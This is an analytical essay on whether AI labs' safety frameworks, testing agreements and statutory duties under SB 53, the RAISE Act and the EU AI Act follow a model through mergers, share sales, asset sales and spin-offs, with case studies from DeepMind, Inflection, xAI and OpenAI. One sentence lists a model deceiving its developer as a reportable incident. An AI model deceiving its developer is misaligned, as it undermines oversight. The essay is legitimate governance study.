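Suppose Alder has a published framework, which it may revise, and a testing agreement with a government institute. The agreement is an enforceable contract with no clause on assignment or change of control. A larger company, Birch, wants Alder's model. The table shows the default position after each kind of deal, leaving aside statutory duties.

| Deal | Who holds the model | Alder's framework | The testing agreement |
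|---|---|---|---|
| Alder merges into Birch | Birch | Any legal duty it created passes to Birch, which can revise the document | Binds Birch |
| Birch buys Alder's shares | Alder, under Birch's control | Remains Alder's and doesn't cover Birch's own models | Binds Alder but not Birch |
| Birch buys the weights and other assets | Birch, and Alder if it keeps a copy | Remains Alder's unless Birch adopts it | Binds Alder unless Birch takes it over or a successor liability exception applies |
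| Birch licenses the model and hires the staff | Alder, and Birch if the licence includes a copy | Remains Alder's, while Birch follows its own rules | Binds Alder, which may no longer have the staff to carry it out |

The share sale looks safest for the testing agreement, but Birch could still keep the next model out of testing without breaching the agreement, by moving Alder's researchers to its own laboratory and training the model there. Alder would still have to give the institute access to its old model, but that access would matter less each month.

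After an asset sale, the institute could argue that Birch is a mere continuation of Alder. Its chances would be best in New York, especially if Birch had kept Alder's name and staff and Alder had closed. This argument would be harder to make after a licence-and-hire deal, because Alder would still exist and own its model. The institute would have to persuade a court that Alder had in effect disappeared when it lost its researchers, and that the licence amounted to a transfer of substantially all Alder's assets.

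Alder could try to prevent these outcomes by adding a sentence to its framework that extends it to any buyer, as 23andMe did in its privacy statement. In an asset sale, that sentence alone probably wouldn't bind Birch, which never signed the framework. Birch would have to make the promise in the purchase contract. Normally only Alder could then enforce it, and Alder might dissolve after distributing the sale price to its shareholders. The contract could therefore give the testing institute or a nonprofit its own right to sue. Birch would probably pay less for a model with that condition, so Alder's shareholders would have to accept a lower price.

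## Whether frontier AI laws follow the developer, the model or the owner

Unlike a purchase contract, a statute can bind a buyer that hasn't agreed to it. Whether it does depends on whether legislators place the duties on the company that trained the model, the company that owns it, or any company that offers it in their territory. The frontier AI laws of California, New York and the European Union all start from the company that made the model, so it is harder to tell whether they cover a company that bought a finished one. New York's legislature passed a rule for such buyers but later repealed it.

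### New York's buyer clause

The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025), the version of the RAISE Act that the legislature passed in June 2025, defines a "large developer" as a person who has trained at least one frontier model and spent more than $100 million on computing power for such training. A buyer becomes "the large developer", with all its duties, if the seller transfers full intellectual property rights in the model, including the right to resell it, and keeps none of them. This applies whatever the buyer's revenue, and even if the buyer has never trained a model.

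Those duties would have applied almost at once. Before deploying a model, a large developer had to adopt and publish a written safety protocol, implement safeguards and record its tests in enough detail for others to repeat them. Deployment included a company's own use of the model, except for training, evaluation and legal compliance, so a buyer would have needed a protocol before any other internal use. The act also prohibited any deployment that would create an unreasonable risk of critical harm, such as a hundred deaths from a biological weapon.

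The first print of the New York State Assembly's *A. 6453* already has the buyer clause in the same words. The clause had a large gap, because it applied only if the seller kept no rights at all. A seller that kept a licence to run the model would have remained the large developer, and the buyer would have had no duties. A licence-and-hire deal would never have met that condition.

The clause also left unclear whether the seller would still have duties after a sale. It could be read as replacing the seller with the buyer, because it refers to "the" large developer, or as binding both, because the seller did train the model. The difference would have mattered for test records, which developers had to keep for as long as the model was deployed plus five years, because the seller might have the only copy after a sale.

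Governor Kathy Hochul signed this version on 19 December 2025 after legislators agreed to change it. In her memorandum, she objected that it imposed broad obligations "without adequate specificity", according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). She signed the replacement on 27 March 2026, according to BillSponsor's *New York Senate Bill 8828* (2026). The June text was to take effect ninety days after becoming law, on 19 March, so the buyer clause may technically have been in force for about a week.

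The replacement, the New York State Senate's *S. 8828*, defines a developer only by who trained the model and doesn't mention recipients. The quoted part of Hochul's memorandum doesn't mention buyers either. Davis Wright Tremaine and Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* both describe the amendment as bringing New York's law closer to California's, which has no buyer clause. New York's buyer clause probably disappeared because the state adopted California's definitions, and there is no sign that anyone argued against it.

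### The disclosure statement

New York did add one rule that refers to ownership. Under section 1428, a large frontier developer needs a current disclosure statement to develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in the state. It must renew the statement every two years, after a material change to the information, and when ownership of the model changes. Because the statute refers to ownership of the model, the ownership trigger doesn't apply if Birch buys Alder's shares. The law firm alert *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* shortens this trigger to "a change in ownership", which could suggest that any takeover counts.

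Alder would probably have to renew anyway, because the statement lists its owners. A privately held developer must name everyone who holds a stake of 5 per cent or more, or has held one in the previous five years. If the developer or its ultimate parent is publicly traded, the list covers only stakes of 50 per cent or more. A new shareholder with 40 per cent could therefore take control of a publicly traded developer without any change to the list.

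The harder question is who must file after Alder sells the weights, because the penalty provision refers to "any person" who develops, deploys or operates a large frontier model without a current disclosure "as required by this section". There are two readings:

- On a broad reading, a buyer that operates the model is such a person and needs a statement of its own.
- On a narrow reading, "as required by this section" leads back to large frontier developers, so a buyer that trained nothing is exempt.

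The passage on ownership lists adds to the confusion by referring to "such owner" when the section has not mentioned an owner earlier. Its drafters may have assumed that the developer and the owner would always be the same company. A court would probably prefer the narrow reading, because judges are reluctant to penalise someone for failing to do something that no provision clearly requires of them.

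The stakes are modest on either reading. The penalty is $1,000 a day, or $365,000 for a full year. The statement lists names, addresses, owners and contact details, but no information about tests or safeguards. The state would learn from it that a model had changed hands, but would have to find out separately what the buyer was doing with the model.

### Duties that depend on revenue

California's SB 53 and the amended RAISE Act share most of their definitions and divide developers into two tiers, frontier developers and large frontier developers. A frontier model is one trained using more than 10^26 computing operations. A large frontier developer is a frontier developer that, "together with its affiliates", had gross revenues above $500 million in the previous calendar year. Affiliates are companies that control the developer, are controlled by it, or share a controller with it.

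Every frontier developer must publish a transparency report when it releases a model, report critical safety incidents to the state, and avoid materially false statements about catastrophic risk. Critical safety incidents include the theft of model weights that leads to injury and a model deceiving its developer in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk. Developers have 15 days to report an incident in California and 72 hours in New York.

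Only large frontier developers must have a safety framework. They must also review it every year, summarise their risk assessments in the transparency report, and send the state a summary of risks from their internal use of models, every three months by default.

The penalties also apply only to the large tier. AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025) sets a maximum of $1 million per violation. New York's maximum is $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one, compared with $10 million and $30 million in the June version. In both states, only the attorney general can sue for these penalties. A frontier developer with revenue below $500 million therefore has duties under both acts but faces no civil penalty under their main enforcement provisions. In California, however, employees who assess safety risks can sue a frontier developer of any size that retaliates against them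 for reporting a danger.

Because of the affiliate test, a large group can't escape the framework duty by putting its laboratory in a small subsidiary. But after a real separation, the former parent's revenue eventually stops counting, so the revenue threshold is the part of both laws that a spin-off is most likely to affect.

Both versions of New York's law apply only to frontier models "developed, deployed, or operating in whole or in part" in the state. Because this limit applies to the model, a developer that moved its headquarters elsewhere would still be covered if the model operated partly in New York. SB 53 has no matching clause, so its territorial reach depends on the general constitutional limits on one state's power over conduct in another.

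Even when these laws cover a buyer, they don't require it to keep the seller's framework. A large frontier developer that materially modifies its own framework must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days. But if Birch already has a framework, it can apply that to Alder's model. Even if Alder's framework was much stricter, Birch doesn't have to publish a justification, because it hasn't modified its own framework.

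### Corporate structures built to avoid liability

A company can also restructure to shield its assets from penalties. California's legislature tried to prevent this in SB 1047, the *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (2024). Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI with a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025) describes the bill as a stricter predecessor of SB 53. The version sent to Governor Gavin Newsom, who vetoed it in 2024, would have required courts to "disregard corporate formalities" and make affiliated companies jointly and severally liable, so the state could have collected the whole amount from any of them.

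A court would first have had to find that the affiliates, when designing their structure, took steps to "purposely and unreasonably limit or avoid liability", and that the structure hindered efforts to recover penalties or damages or to obtain a court order. Suppose that Alder's parent moved the model into a subsidiary with no cash, which then released it unsafely. The state could have pursued the parent, but only by proving why the parent chose that arrangement.

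An earlier version of New York's *A. 6453* copied the clause almost word for word. The clause is not in the version passed in June 2025, the 2026 amendment or California's SB 53, so it has never been law in either state. Courts can still disregard a company's separate legal personality in cases of serious abuse ("piercing the corporate veil"), but they seldom do.

How far the clause would have applied to spin-offs is also unclear. If the companies had to be affiliates when the state sued, a parent could have avoided liability by completing the separation first. If they only had to be affiliates when they designed the corporate structure, a parent that shifted risks to a subsidiary and then spun it off would have remained liable. Under either reading, the clause would not have covered an unrelated buyer.

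The clause's absence matters less while penalties are low. Few groups would reorganise to avoid SB 53's maximum penalty of $1 million. SB 1047 set higher penalties for serious violations, at up to 10 per cent of the cost of the computing power used in training, and up to 30 per cent for repeat violations. For a model trained with computing power that cost $100 million, that is up to $10 million and then $30 million, plus damages. The clause would matter more if a legislature raised the penalties, or if an AI model caused deaths and the victims sued a subsidiary that couldn't pay.

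### What triggers a new report

Under both state laws, a frontier developer must publish a transparency report before or when it deploys "a new frontier model or a substantially modified version" of an existing one. If Birch buys Alder's shares, dismisses the staff who tested the model and keeps selling it unchanged, no new report is due, because a change of owner does not trigger the requirement. A large developer has a good deal of control over whether a modified model needs a new report, because its own framework sets out how it decides that a modification is substantial.

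However, selling a model's weights to an outside company can count as deploying the model, because deployment means making it available to a third party for "use, modification, copying, or combination with other software". If Alder sells a model it has never released, it must therefore publish a report no later than the sale. The Seoul commitments leave this point open. If Alder has already released the model, the model is no longer new, and the sale requires no further report.

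An exception covers making a model available mainly so that the recipient can develop or evaluate it. A buyer that planned to continue training the model could argue that its purchase qualifies. The exception seems to be meant for contractors and outside testers, but its wording isn't limited to them. Neither law states whether an affiliate is a "third party", so it is also unclear whether a parent deploys a model by giving the weights to a foreign subsidiary.

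The rules on protecting weights don't fill the gap, because a framework must describe how the developer secures unreleased weights against "unauthorized modification or transfer", and a sale approved by the board is authorised. The recurring duties are more useful. If a new owner started using the model heavily inside the company and a large developer assessed the risk, it would send the state a summary on the usual schedule, which may be months after the change.

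A change of owner should arguably trigger a new risk assessment. Risk depends partly on who guards the weights, who can use the model and who responds when something goes wrong, and a sale can change all of these at once. The objection is that many sales change none of them, and retesting identical weights costs money and may find nothing new. A narrower rule could require the new owner to state within a fixed period which safeguards it has kept. That would cost little and give outsiders a dated record, which they usually lack.

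### Enforcement and federal pre-emption

Under SB 53, California's Office of Emergency Services must begin publishing anonymised summaries of safety incidents in January 2027. By 1 January 2027, the state's Department of Technology must also recommend whether to update the definitions of "frontier developer" and "large frontier developer". It could suggest extending them to buyers, although the statute directs it to focus on keeping up with technology and international standards.

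New York's law takes effect on 1 January 2027, so no court has yet interpreted the ownership clause. The new oversight office made its first full-time hire in September (Spangler, *NYS' new AI oversight office gets first full-time hire, Gov. Hochul announces*, 2026). It opened a registration portal on 10 November, according to Chip Dispatch's *New York Opens AI Safety Registration Portal* (2026), which adds that an Illinois law, SB 315, also starts in 2027. A week later, New York's attorney general announced a unit to enforce the RAISE Act (EconoTimes, *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act*, 2026). The oversight office can write regulations and decide the form of the disclosure statement. Within the limits of the statute, it could use these powers to clarify who files after a sale.

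Federal law could displace all of this. On 11 December 2025 President Trump ordered federal agencies to challenge state AI laws that impede a "minimally burdensome national standard", according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025). An executive order can't repeal a state statute, and pre-empting (displacing) one requires an act of Congress or a rule that Congress has authorised. EPIC, a privacy group, argues that no president or agency can erase state AI laws and has contested each federal attempt to do so since December 2025, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026).

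In June 2026 a Republican and a Democratic member of the House published a draft bill that would pre-empt state AI laws for three years (Roll Call, *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws*, 2026). Democrats take control of both chambers of Congress in January 2027. *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy* (Smith, 2026) forecasts that the midterm elections won't end the patchwork of state laws but could lead to a federal standard. SB 53 gives way to federal law by its own terms. It also gives way where it strictly conflicts with a developer's contract with a federal agency, so a new government contract could change Alder's duties without any change of owner.

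### The European Union's "provider"

The EU's AI Act of 2024 places its duties on the provider of a general-purpose AI model. The provider is whoever develops the model, or has it developed, and places it on the market under their own name or trademark. Placing it on the market means making it available in the EU for the first time. The provider can be based anywhere, but one outside the EU normally has to appoint a representative there.

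The Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of the American threshold. The provider of such a model must evaluate it, assess and reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect it against theft. These duties apply regardless of the provider's revenue. Under the Act's timetable, they began to apply in August 2025, and the European Commission gained the power to enforce them a year later. Fines can reach 3 per cent of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

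The Act doesn't state what happens when a provider sells a model that is already on the market. For high-risk AI systems, such as products for recruitment or credit scoring, it explicitly makes a company the provider if it puts its own name on an existing system. It has no equivalent rule for general-purpose models. The omission may have been deliberate, in which case Alder remains the provider after a sale. Alternatively, a buyer that takes over the model's development and sells it under its own name may itself meet the definition of a provider. The Commission would have a practical reason to hold the buyer responsible, because Alder can't evaluate or repair a model it no longer controls.

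Under guidelines the Commission published in July 2025, a company that modifies a model becomes a provider if it uses more than one third of the computing power that went into training the original. If the company can't find out or estimate the original figure, and the original poses systemic risk, the threshold is one third of 10^25 operations, or about 3.3 × 10^24. The guidelines set out how the Commission will apply the Act, but the EU's Court of Justice has the final say on what the Act means.

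The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, also from July 2025, is voluntary. Providers that sign it can use it to show that they comply with the Act, and others must show this by different means. Most large Western developers signed, but Meta refused and xAI accepted only the chapter on safety and security. If Alder had signed and Birch had not, Birch could take over the model without being held to the Code, but as the new provider it would still have to comply with the Act.

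Under the safety chapter, a change of ownership could indirectly require a signatory to update its report on a model. Signatories must update the report if they have reason to think their justification for accepting the model's risks no longer holds. A sale that led the security team to resign could meet that condition, at least if the justification relied on the team's work.

### Alder under the statutes

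Suppose it is 2027 and both state laws are in force. Alder trained its model with 3 × 10^26 operations, three times the American threshold and thirty times the European one. It earns $300 million a year and belongs to a group that earns $2 billion. Alder is a large frontier developer because of its group's revenue, and it owes every duty described above.

In a spin-off on 1 July, the group makes Alder an independent company that keeps the weights. Alder is still a frontier developer because it trained the model, but the revenue test can be read in two ways. If "its affiliates" means the affiliates it has now, only Alder's own $300 million counts, and it leaves the large tier on the day of the separation. If the phrase includes companies that were affiliates when they earned the revenue, Alder stays in the large tier until the start of 2029. The relevant figure for the rest of 2027 is the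 group's $2 billion from 2026. For 2028 it is $1.15 billion, which is Alder's $300 million plus half a year of the other companies' $1.7 billion.

The two dates are eighteen months apart, and the wording favours the earlier one because it defines an affiliate in the present tense. Once Alder was outside the large tier, its framework would become voluntary again. It would still owe transparency and incident reports, but neither state could fine it under these acts for failing to publish them.

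The former parent would normally have no obligations, because it did not train a model. But New York defines a "person" to include a group of persons acting in concert. If the parent had helped to run the training, the state could argue that it was also a frontier developer, and its remaining revenue would put it in the large tier.

The spin-off does not change Alder's duties in Europe, but it may lower the maximum fine. Three per cent of Alder's turnover is $9 million, so the €15 million figure would apply. Before the separation, the maximum would have been $60 million if the Commission could count the whole group's turnover.

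Suppose Alder leaves the group on 1 July by merging with Birch, which earns $400 million and has never trained a frontier model. If Birch merges a subsidiary into Alder, Alder survives with Birch as its affiliate. Together they earned $700 million in the preceding year, so Alder stays in the large tier.

If Alder merges directly into Birch, Birch should probably be treated as a frontier developer, because merger law treats the surviving company as a continuation of both. Read literally, the statute would not give Birch that status, since Birch has not trained a frontier model, although it would still inherit any duty Alder had already incurred. Under that reading, any developer could escape the statute by merging into a company that had never trained a frontier model.

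Even then, Birch's revenue for the preceding year was only $400 million, unless a court adds Alder's. If no court does, Birch joins the large tier in January 2028, when its 2027 revenue includes half a year of Alder's and reaches $550 million. The same business could therefore go six months without a legal duty to have a framework, simply because of which company survived.

**A sale of the weights.** Finally, suppose Alder stays in its group but sells the weights and all rights in the model to Cedar, a firm with $50 million in revenue. Cedar fine-tunes the model (trains it a little further for a particular purpose) using 10^24 operations. The table compares that figure with each computing test.

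| Rule | When a modifier is covered | Cedar's position |
|---|---|---|
| SB 1047 (vetoed) | It uses at least 3 × 10^25 operations, costing more than $10 million | Not covered, at one thirtieth of the threshold |
| SB 53 and the amended RAISE Act, narrow reading | It uses more than 10^26 operations itself | Not covered, at one hundredth of the threshold |
| SB 53 and the amended RAISE Act, broad reading | The original training and the modification together exceed 10^26 | Covered, at 3.01 × 10^26 |
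| EU guidelines | It uses more than a third of the original computing power, here 10^26 | Not covered, at one hundredth of the threshold |

The two readings of the American laws arise because two definitions are hard to reconcile. The definition of a frontier model counts later fine-tuning together with the original training run, which supports the broad reading. But the definition of a frontier developer depends on how much computing power "the person has used", and Cedar has used very little. The narrow reading fits those words better, and it avoids making every small firm that adapts a frontier model a frontier developer.

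Cedar would have few duties even on the broad reading. With $50 million in revenue, it would be in the lower tier. It would have to report incidents and publish a transparency report if its changes were substantial, but it would not face a civil penalty for failing to do so. New York's amendment made the most difference to this kind of sale. Under the June 2025 version of the RAISE Act, Cedar would have been a large developer whatever its revenue. It would have had to adopt a safety protocol and could have faced a $10 million penalty for a first violation.

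On the narrow reading, Alder is the only frontier developer left, and it no longer has the model. It must report critical safety incidents involving "its frontier models". If that means models it owns, nobody has to report an incident involving Cedar's copy. If it means models it trained, Alder must report such an incident, but the deadline starts only when Alder learns of it, which may never happen. Alder could use the sale contract to require Cedar to notify it of any incident, but neither state's law requires Alder to do this.

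## What happened to safety governance when laboratories reorganised

Several AI laboratories have been through deals like Alder's. For each, an outsider can ask what the company promised, what moved to the successor, what the successor reissued and who can enforce the promises. OpenAI's restructuring provides the most evidence because two state attorneys general negotiated written safety terms before they let it proceed. The other cases had no such terms, and the earliest predates frontier models.

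### DeepMind Health

DeepMind, the London laboratory that Google bought in 2014, built a hospital app called Streams that alerted staff to patients with signs of kidney injury. The Royal Free hospital trust gave it the records of about 1.6 million patients, and in 2017 Britain's data protection regulator found that the trust had broken the law by sharing them. To reassure the public, DeepMind had promised in 2016 never to link patient data to Google accounts, products or services, and had appointed an unpaid panel of independent reviewers to examine its health work and publish annual reports.

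In November 2018 DeepMind announced that the Streams team would join Google itself and the panel would close. It said it had set up the panel for a British company, and the structure was unlikely to suit a global business. DeepMind had created the panel itself, so it could close it without anyone's permission. Julia Powles, a legal scholar who had studied the Royal Free deal, accused DeepMind of breaking its promise about patient data. DeepMind replied that the hospitals still controlled the records, which would stay separate from Google's other data.

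The hospitals had more say than the panel because they had contracts. By the time the move finished in September 2019, five hospital trusts had signed with Google, and a sixth, Yeovil, had decided not to. Patients had no such choice. One of them sued Google and DeepMind over the original transfer of records, on behalf of all 1.6 million patients, but the High Court struck out the claim in 2023 and the Court of Appeal upheld that decision in 2024.

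The case concerns patient data, so it is only an analogy for model safety. A safety framework usually combines a promise with a way of checking it, but here the two were separated. Google took on the promise, at least in its contracts with hospitals, and the panel that would have reported on it disappeared.

### Inflection and 01.AI

Inflection AI, a Californian start-up, was one of seven companies that made voluntary safety commitments to the White House in July 2023. These included testing models before release and protecting unreleased weights. That October, before the Bletchley Park summit, it published a general account of its safety practices at the British government's request.

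In March 2024 two of Inflection's founders and most of its roughly 70 staff left for Microsoft. Microsoft paid about $650 million, according to press reports, mostly for a non-exclusive licence to Inflection's models. Inflection kept its model weights, name and pledges, and turned to selling AI to businesses.

By the time Inflection signed the Seoul commitments in May 2024, most of the people who could have written its missing safety framework already worked for Microsoft. Microsoft's own published framework covers whatever they build there. Microsoft's hiring deal left Inflection with little capacity to keep its promise to publish a framework, which was not legally enforceable, and Inflection had less reason to keep it once it had stopped competing to build the largest models.

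Britain's Competition and Markets Authority examined the deal and decided in September 2024 that hiring Inflection's team and licensing its technology amounted to a merger under British law. It cleared the deal because Inflection was too weak a competitor for its loss to matter. A regulator can therefore treat a licence-and-hire deal as a takeover if the law it applies is broad enough. But the authority's concern was competition, so it had no reason to ask about Inflection's safety pledges.

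01.AI, a Beijing start-up founded by the investor Kai-Fu Lee, also changed its strategy before signing the Seoul commitments. Lee said in January 2025 that the company would stop training the largest models and concentrate on smaller ones and business applications. Some of its researchers moved to a joint laboratory with the technology group Alibaba. The company signed in February 2025 and has not published a framework.

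01.AI has since restructured its offshore holding company. Chinese start-ups often set up a parent company in a place such as the Cayman Islands so that foreign investors can buy shares. The Seoul list of signatories gives only the name "01.ai", which could mean the offshore parent, the Chinese company or the whole group, so an outsider can't tell whether the restructuring changed the signatory. The restructuring didn't affect the models 01.AI had already released with open weights, since anyone who had downloaded a copy could keep using it.

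Both companies are weak evidence that restructuring makes commitments lapse, because they had given up all or most of their frontier development before they signed. Their cases are better evidence about the pledge itself, which let companies join without showing that they had the staff or plans to carry it out.

### xAI, X and SpaceX

Elon Musk's AI company, xAI, has changed its parent twice while continuing to train frontier models. In March 2025 it combined with X, Musk's social network, under a new holding company, in a share exchange that valued xAI at $80 billion and X at $33 billion. In February 2026 SpaceX bought the combined business in another share exchange, which valued it at $250 billion and SpaceX at $1 trillion. According to press reports, SpaceX used a US merger structure in which one of its subsidiaries merged into xAI. xAI survived as a wholly owned subsidiary, which kept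 its debts and legal liabilities separate from SpaceX's.

Under the default rules, such a deal leaves xAI's promises with xAI and creates none for SpaceX. xAI published a draft of its safety framework in February 2025 and said the final version would follow within three months. It missed that deadline, which fell after the combination with X, and published the final version in August. The timing doesn't suggest that either deal caused the delay. Such delays are common in this industry, and Musk controlled xAI before and after the combination with X.

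xAI's framework lasted at least four months after the sale to SpaceX, since the *AI Safety Index* still credited the company with one in June 2026. After the sale, xAI also voluntarily entered a testing agreement with CAISI, which suggests it had not used the sale to get rid of its obligations. But the agreement names xAI, and if SpaceX trained a model through a different subsidiary, neither the framework nor the agreement would clearly cover it.

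California's framework requirement is harder to avoid in this way, because any SpaceX subsidiary that trained a frontier model would count as a large developer due to SpaceX's revenue.

One commitment did disappear, but before either deal. xAI began in 2023 as a Nevada benefit corporation, with a public purpose in its founding documents, and had given up that status by May 2024. The change went unnoticed until the press reported it more than a year later. Unlike OpenAI, xAI had no nonprofit parent, so no attorney general had charitable assets to protect.

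### OpenAI's old and new structures

OpenAI started in 2015 as a Delaware nonprofit. In 2019 it set up a for-profit arm that could raise money from investors but capped their returns. The cap for the earliest investors was 100 times their investment. Profits above the caps would go to the nonprofit, whose board controlled the whole business. In December 2024 OpenAI proposed to end that control, but it revised the plan after the attorneys general of Delaware and California objected. Board chair Bret Taylor acknowledged that discussions with the two states had led to the change, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025).

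The table draws on a comparison by Not For Private Gain, the watchdog campaign.

| | Structure from 2019 | Proposal of December 2024 | Outcome in October 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mission ranks above profit | In all decisions | No | In safety and security decisions |
| Nonprofit's control | It manages the business | It votes as a minority shareholder | It appoints the directors and can veto safety decisions |
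| Attorneys general's oversight | Through the nonprofit's control | Almost none | Through the nonprofit's remaining powers and 20 agreed terms |
| Special right to govern AGI | Yes | Not mentioned | No |
| Nonprofit's financial stake | About 2 per cent, plus profits above the caps | Roughly 9 to 19 per cent | 26 per cent, plus a right to more shares if the value rises tenfold within 15 years |

OpenAI's models, staff and executives stayed together when a new public benefit corporation, OpenAI Group PBC, took over the business from the old for-profit company. The nonprofit became the OpenAI Foundation, and Microsoft received about 27 per cent of the corporation. Microsoft's rights to OpenAI's technology no longer exclude AGI. The earlier exclusion had left OpenAI free not to commercialise AGI.

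Usually nobody can enforce a safety promise to the public or agree to change it, but in OpenAI's case nonprofit law gave Delaware's attorney general that role. The attorney general represents a nonprofit's beneficiaries, and the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) identifies OpenAI's as "all of humanity". Attorney General Kathy Jennings opened her review of the deal in October 2024 and hired outside lawyers and a financial adviser to help. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, supervises charitable assets held in his state. Neither attorney general could have done the same if Alder, an ordinary company, had reorganised.

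### What the attorneys general obtained

The two states' terms are nearly the same. The most important one for safety requires the corporation's directors to consider only the mission on safety and security questions, whereas directors of an ordinary public benefit corporation would balance the mission against shareholders' financial interests. OpenAI wrote this rule into the corporation's certificate of incorporation, so it binds new directors as well as those who agreed to it.

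The Safety and Security Committee stayed with the nonprofit. It can demand safeguards or halt a release even when the company's own risk thresholds would permit it, so it could still apply a stricter threshold if executives weakened one. Its chair, the computer scientist Zico Kolter, cannot be a director of the corporation, but he can attend all its board meetings and receives the same safety information as its directors.

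The committee's authority over the corporation depends on a contract between the corporation and the nonprofit. Under the California Attorney General's memorandum, this contract must give the committee "an effective approval right" over safety and security actions, consistent with its practice before the restructuring. That practice was based on a board resolution of September 2024. The attorney general is entitled to see the contract, but OpenAI hasn't published the contract or the resolution, so the public can't tell which decisions need approval.

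Other terms are meant to help the nonprofit use its powers. The corporation must supply it with staff, technology and other resources without charge, and if the two disagree about how much is reasonable, the nonprofit's board decides. The corporation must publish a report on its progress towards the mission at least once a year. Its senior managers must be available to meet the attorney general's office every quarter, and a committee of nonprofit directors twice a year. Directors who sit on both boards receive annual training on their separate duties.

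Bonta explained his decision in the California Department of Justice's *Attorney General Bonta Issues Statement on OpenAI's Recapitalization Plan* (2025), saying that his office had won concessions on charitable assets and safety, and a commitment that OpenAI would stay in California. The memorandum makes the commitment to stay subject to the boards' duties under Delaware law and the nonprofit's ability to advance the mission, so directors who concluded that the mission required a move could argue that they were free to move the company after giving notice.

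### How long the terms last

The memorandum has no expiry date, and OpenAI and the attorney general can end it only by written agreement. But several of its terms last only while the nonprofit holds its Class N shares, which carry the right to appoint directors. The nonprofit's board alone decides whether to give up those shares.

The attorney general would normally get notice before the holder of the Class N shares gave them up. The 21-day notice rule covers a change of control, a headquarters move, changes to the corporation's mission, and amendments that materially reduce the rights of the Class N shares. It doesn't specifically mention giving up the shares, but that would probably count as a change of control. The memorandum doesn't give the attorney general a veto. He would have three weeks to persuade the board or go to court, where he could argue that the directors were breaching their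 duty to the mission.

The rule on directors' safety decisions has similar protection. It is in the certificate's public-purpose article, and the corporation can't amend that article without the nonprofit's written approval. The nonprofit must notify the attorney general before any material change to the committee's powers, but the memorandum sets no minimum notice period.

All of this depends on the nonprofit's directors, most of whom are also directors of the corporation. To loosen the terms, they would propose the change as directors of one body and approve it as directors of the other. The attorney general could challenge them for disloyalty to the mission, but disloyalty is harder to prove than a missed deadline or an unpublished report.

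Other shareholders also have some influence over the board. According to Not For Private Gain, they can dismiss directors by a two-thirds vote, though no more than a third of the board in any twelve months. If every share carries one vote and the nonprofit opposes the dismissal with its 26 per cent, about 90 per cent of the remaining shares would have to support it. A stock market listing would make dismissal easier by diluting the nonprofit's stake. If that stake fell to 15 per cent, dismissal would need about 78 per cent of the remaining shares. The nonprofit would still choose the replacements.

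Stan (2026) reported in *42 state AGs probe OpenAI days after IPO filing* that OpenAI had filed confidentially for a listing by June 2026. Selling new shares to the public wouldn't by itself end the Class N rights or the memorandum. But it would add shareholders who have a financial interest in faster releases and no stake in the mission beyond what the certificate provides.

### Compliance in the first year

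In September 2026 Not For Private Gain assessed each of the 20 terms. It judged that OpenAI had complied with five and presumed compliance with eight more. It classed three as potential breaches, one as partly met, one as uncertain and two as too early to judge. Even a well-informed critic could confirm compliance with only a quarter of the terms from public evidence. The eight presumptions mostly concern matters that outsiders can't observe, such as the meetings with the attorney general, the directors' training and the committee's contract.

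The potential breaches concern the directors' duty on safety, the resources that the nonprofit receives, and the requirement that most of the corporation's directors be independent. The corporation's board judges the independence of its own members. It meets a narrow definition of independence because Sam Altman, the chief executive, is the only director who works for the company. Two directors who joined both boards in July 2026 run companies that are significant OpenAI customers. *OpenAI Report Card*, an advocates' assessment of the first year, adds that Altman and another director held shares in Cerebras, a chipmaker with which OpenAI signed a $20 billion contract about two months after the memorandum. These interests make it harder to rely on the directors' own view of their independence, though they don't show that anybody made a bad safety decision.

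One of the memorandum's outstanding terms gave OpenAI a year to appoint a second director who would sit on the nonprofit's board but not the corporation's. OpenAI met it about six weeks early, on 9 September, when Paul Christiano, a prominent AI safety researcher, joined the nonprofit's board. *OpenAI Report Card* calls the appointment the bare minimum, since nine of the eleven nonprofit directors still sat on both boards. Christiano's background suits the committee's work better than a typical company director's, so his appointment may matter more than the overlap suggests.

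The critics disagree about the mission. *OpenAI Report Card* objects that OpenAI removed references to safety from its mission statement during the restructuring. Not For Private Gain marks the same term as met because it found no public change to the mission since then. The memorandum refers to the mission in the nonprofit's certificate of incorporation, so a shorter version elsewhere would not by itself breach the memorandum. It could still affect how staff and investors understand the company's purpose.

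OpenAI's main safety framework, the Preparedness Framework, dates from April 2025, six months before the restructuring. It provides for a review at least once a year, but the new corporation had not reissued it by September 2026. The framework did not mention the two separate entities or the committee's power to go beyond its thresholds. OpenAI still applied it. When tests suggested that an unreleased model, Astra, was close to the "critical" level for cyberattacks, the company paused some of its training and evaluation.

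The framework contained no safeguards for models at the critical level. OpenAI had planned to add them before any model reached that level, but Astra reached it first. In August 2026 OpenAI announced that it would update the framework and slow its training in the meantime. It restarted its largest training run on 28 August.

In May 2026 the corporation published a second document, the Frontier Governance Framework, to comply with California's SB 53 and the European Union's Code of Practice. Not For Private Gain considers it a weaker version of the first:

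- The Preparedness Framework requires OpenAI to stop further development once a model reaches a critical capability. The newer document has no such rule.
- The older document commits OpenAI to working with outside evaluators, while under the newer one it "may solicit and obtain input".
- The older document covers models that OpenAI uses internally. The newer one is mostly about models that it deploys externally.

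Under SB 53, California can penalise OpenAI for breaking the newer framework but not the older one. The company has therefore made its narrower promises legally binding and left the broader ones voluntary. This is the clearest example of a successor issuing a weaker document, but the restructuring probably didn't cause it. SB 53 applies to large developers whatever their corporate form, and any company that faces penalties for breaking its own framework has a reason to promise less in it.

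### The Hugging Face attack

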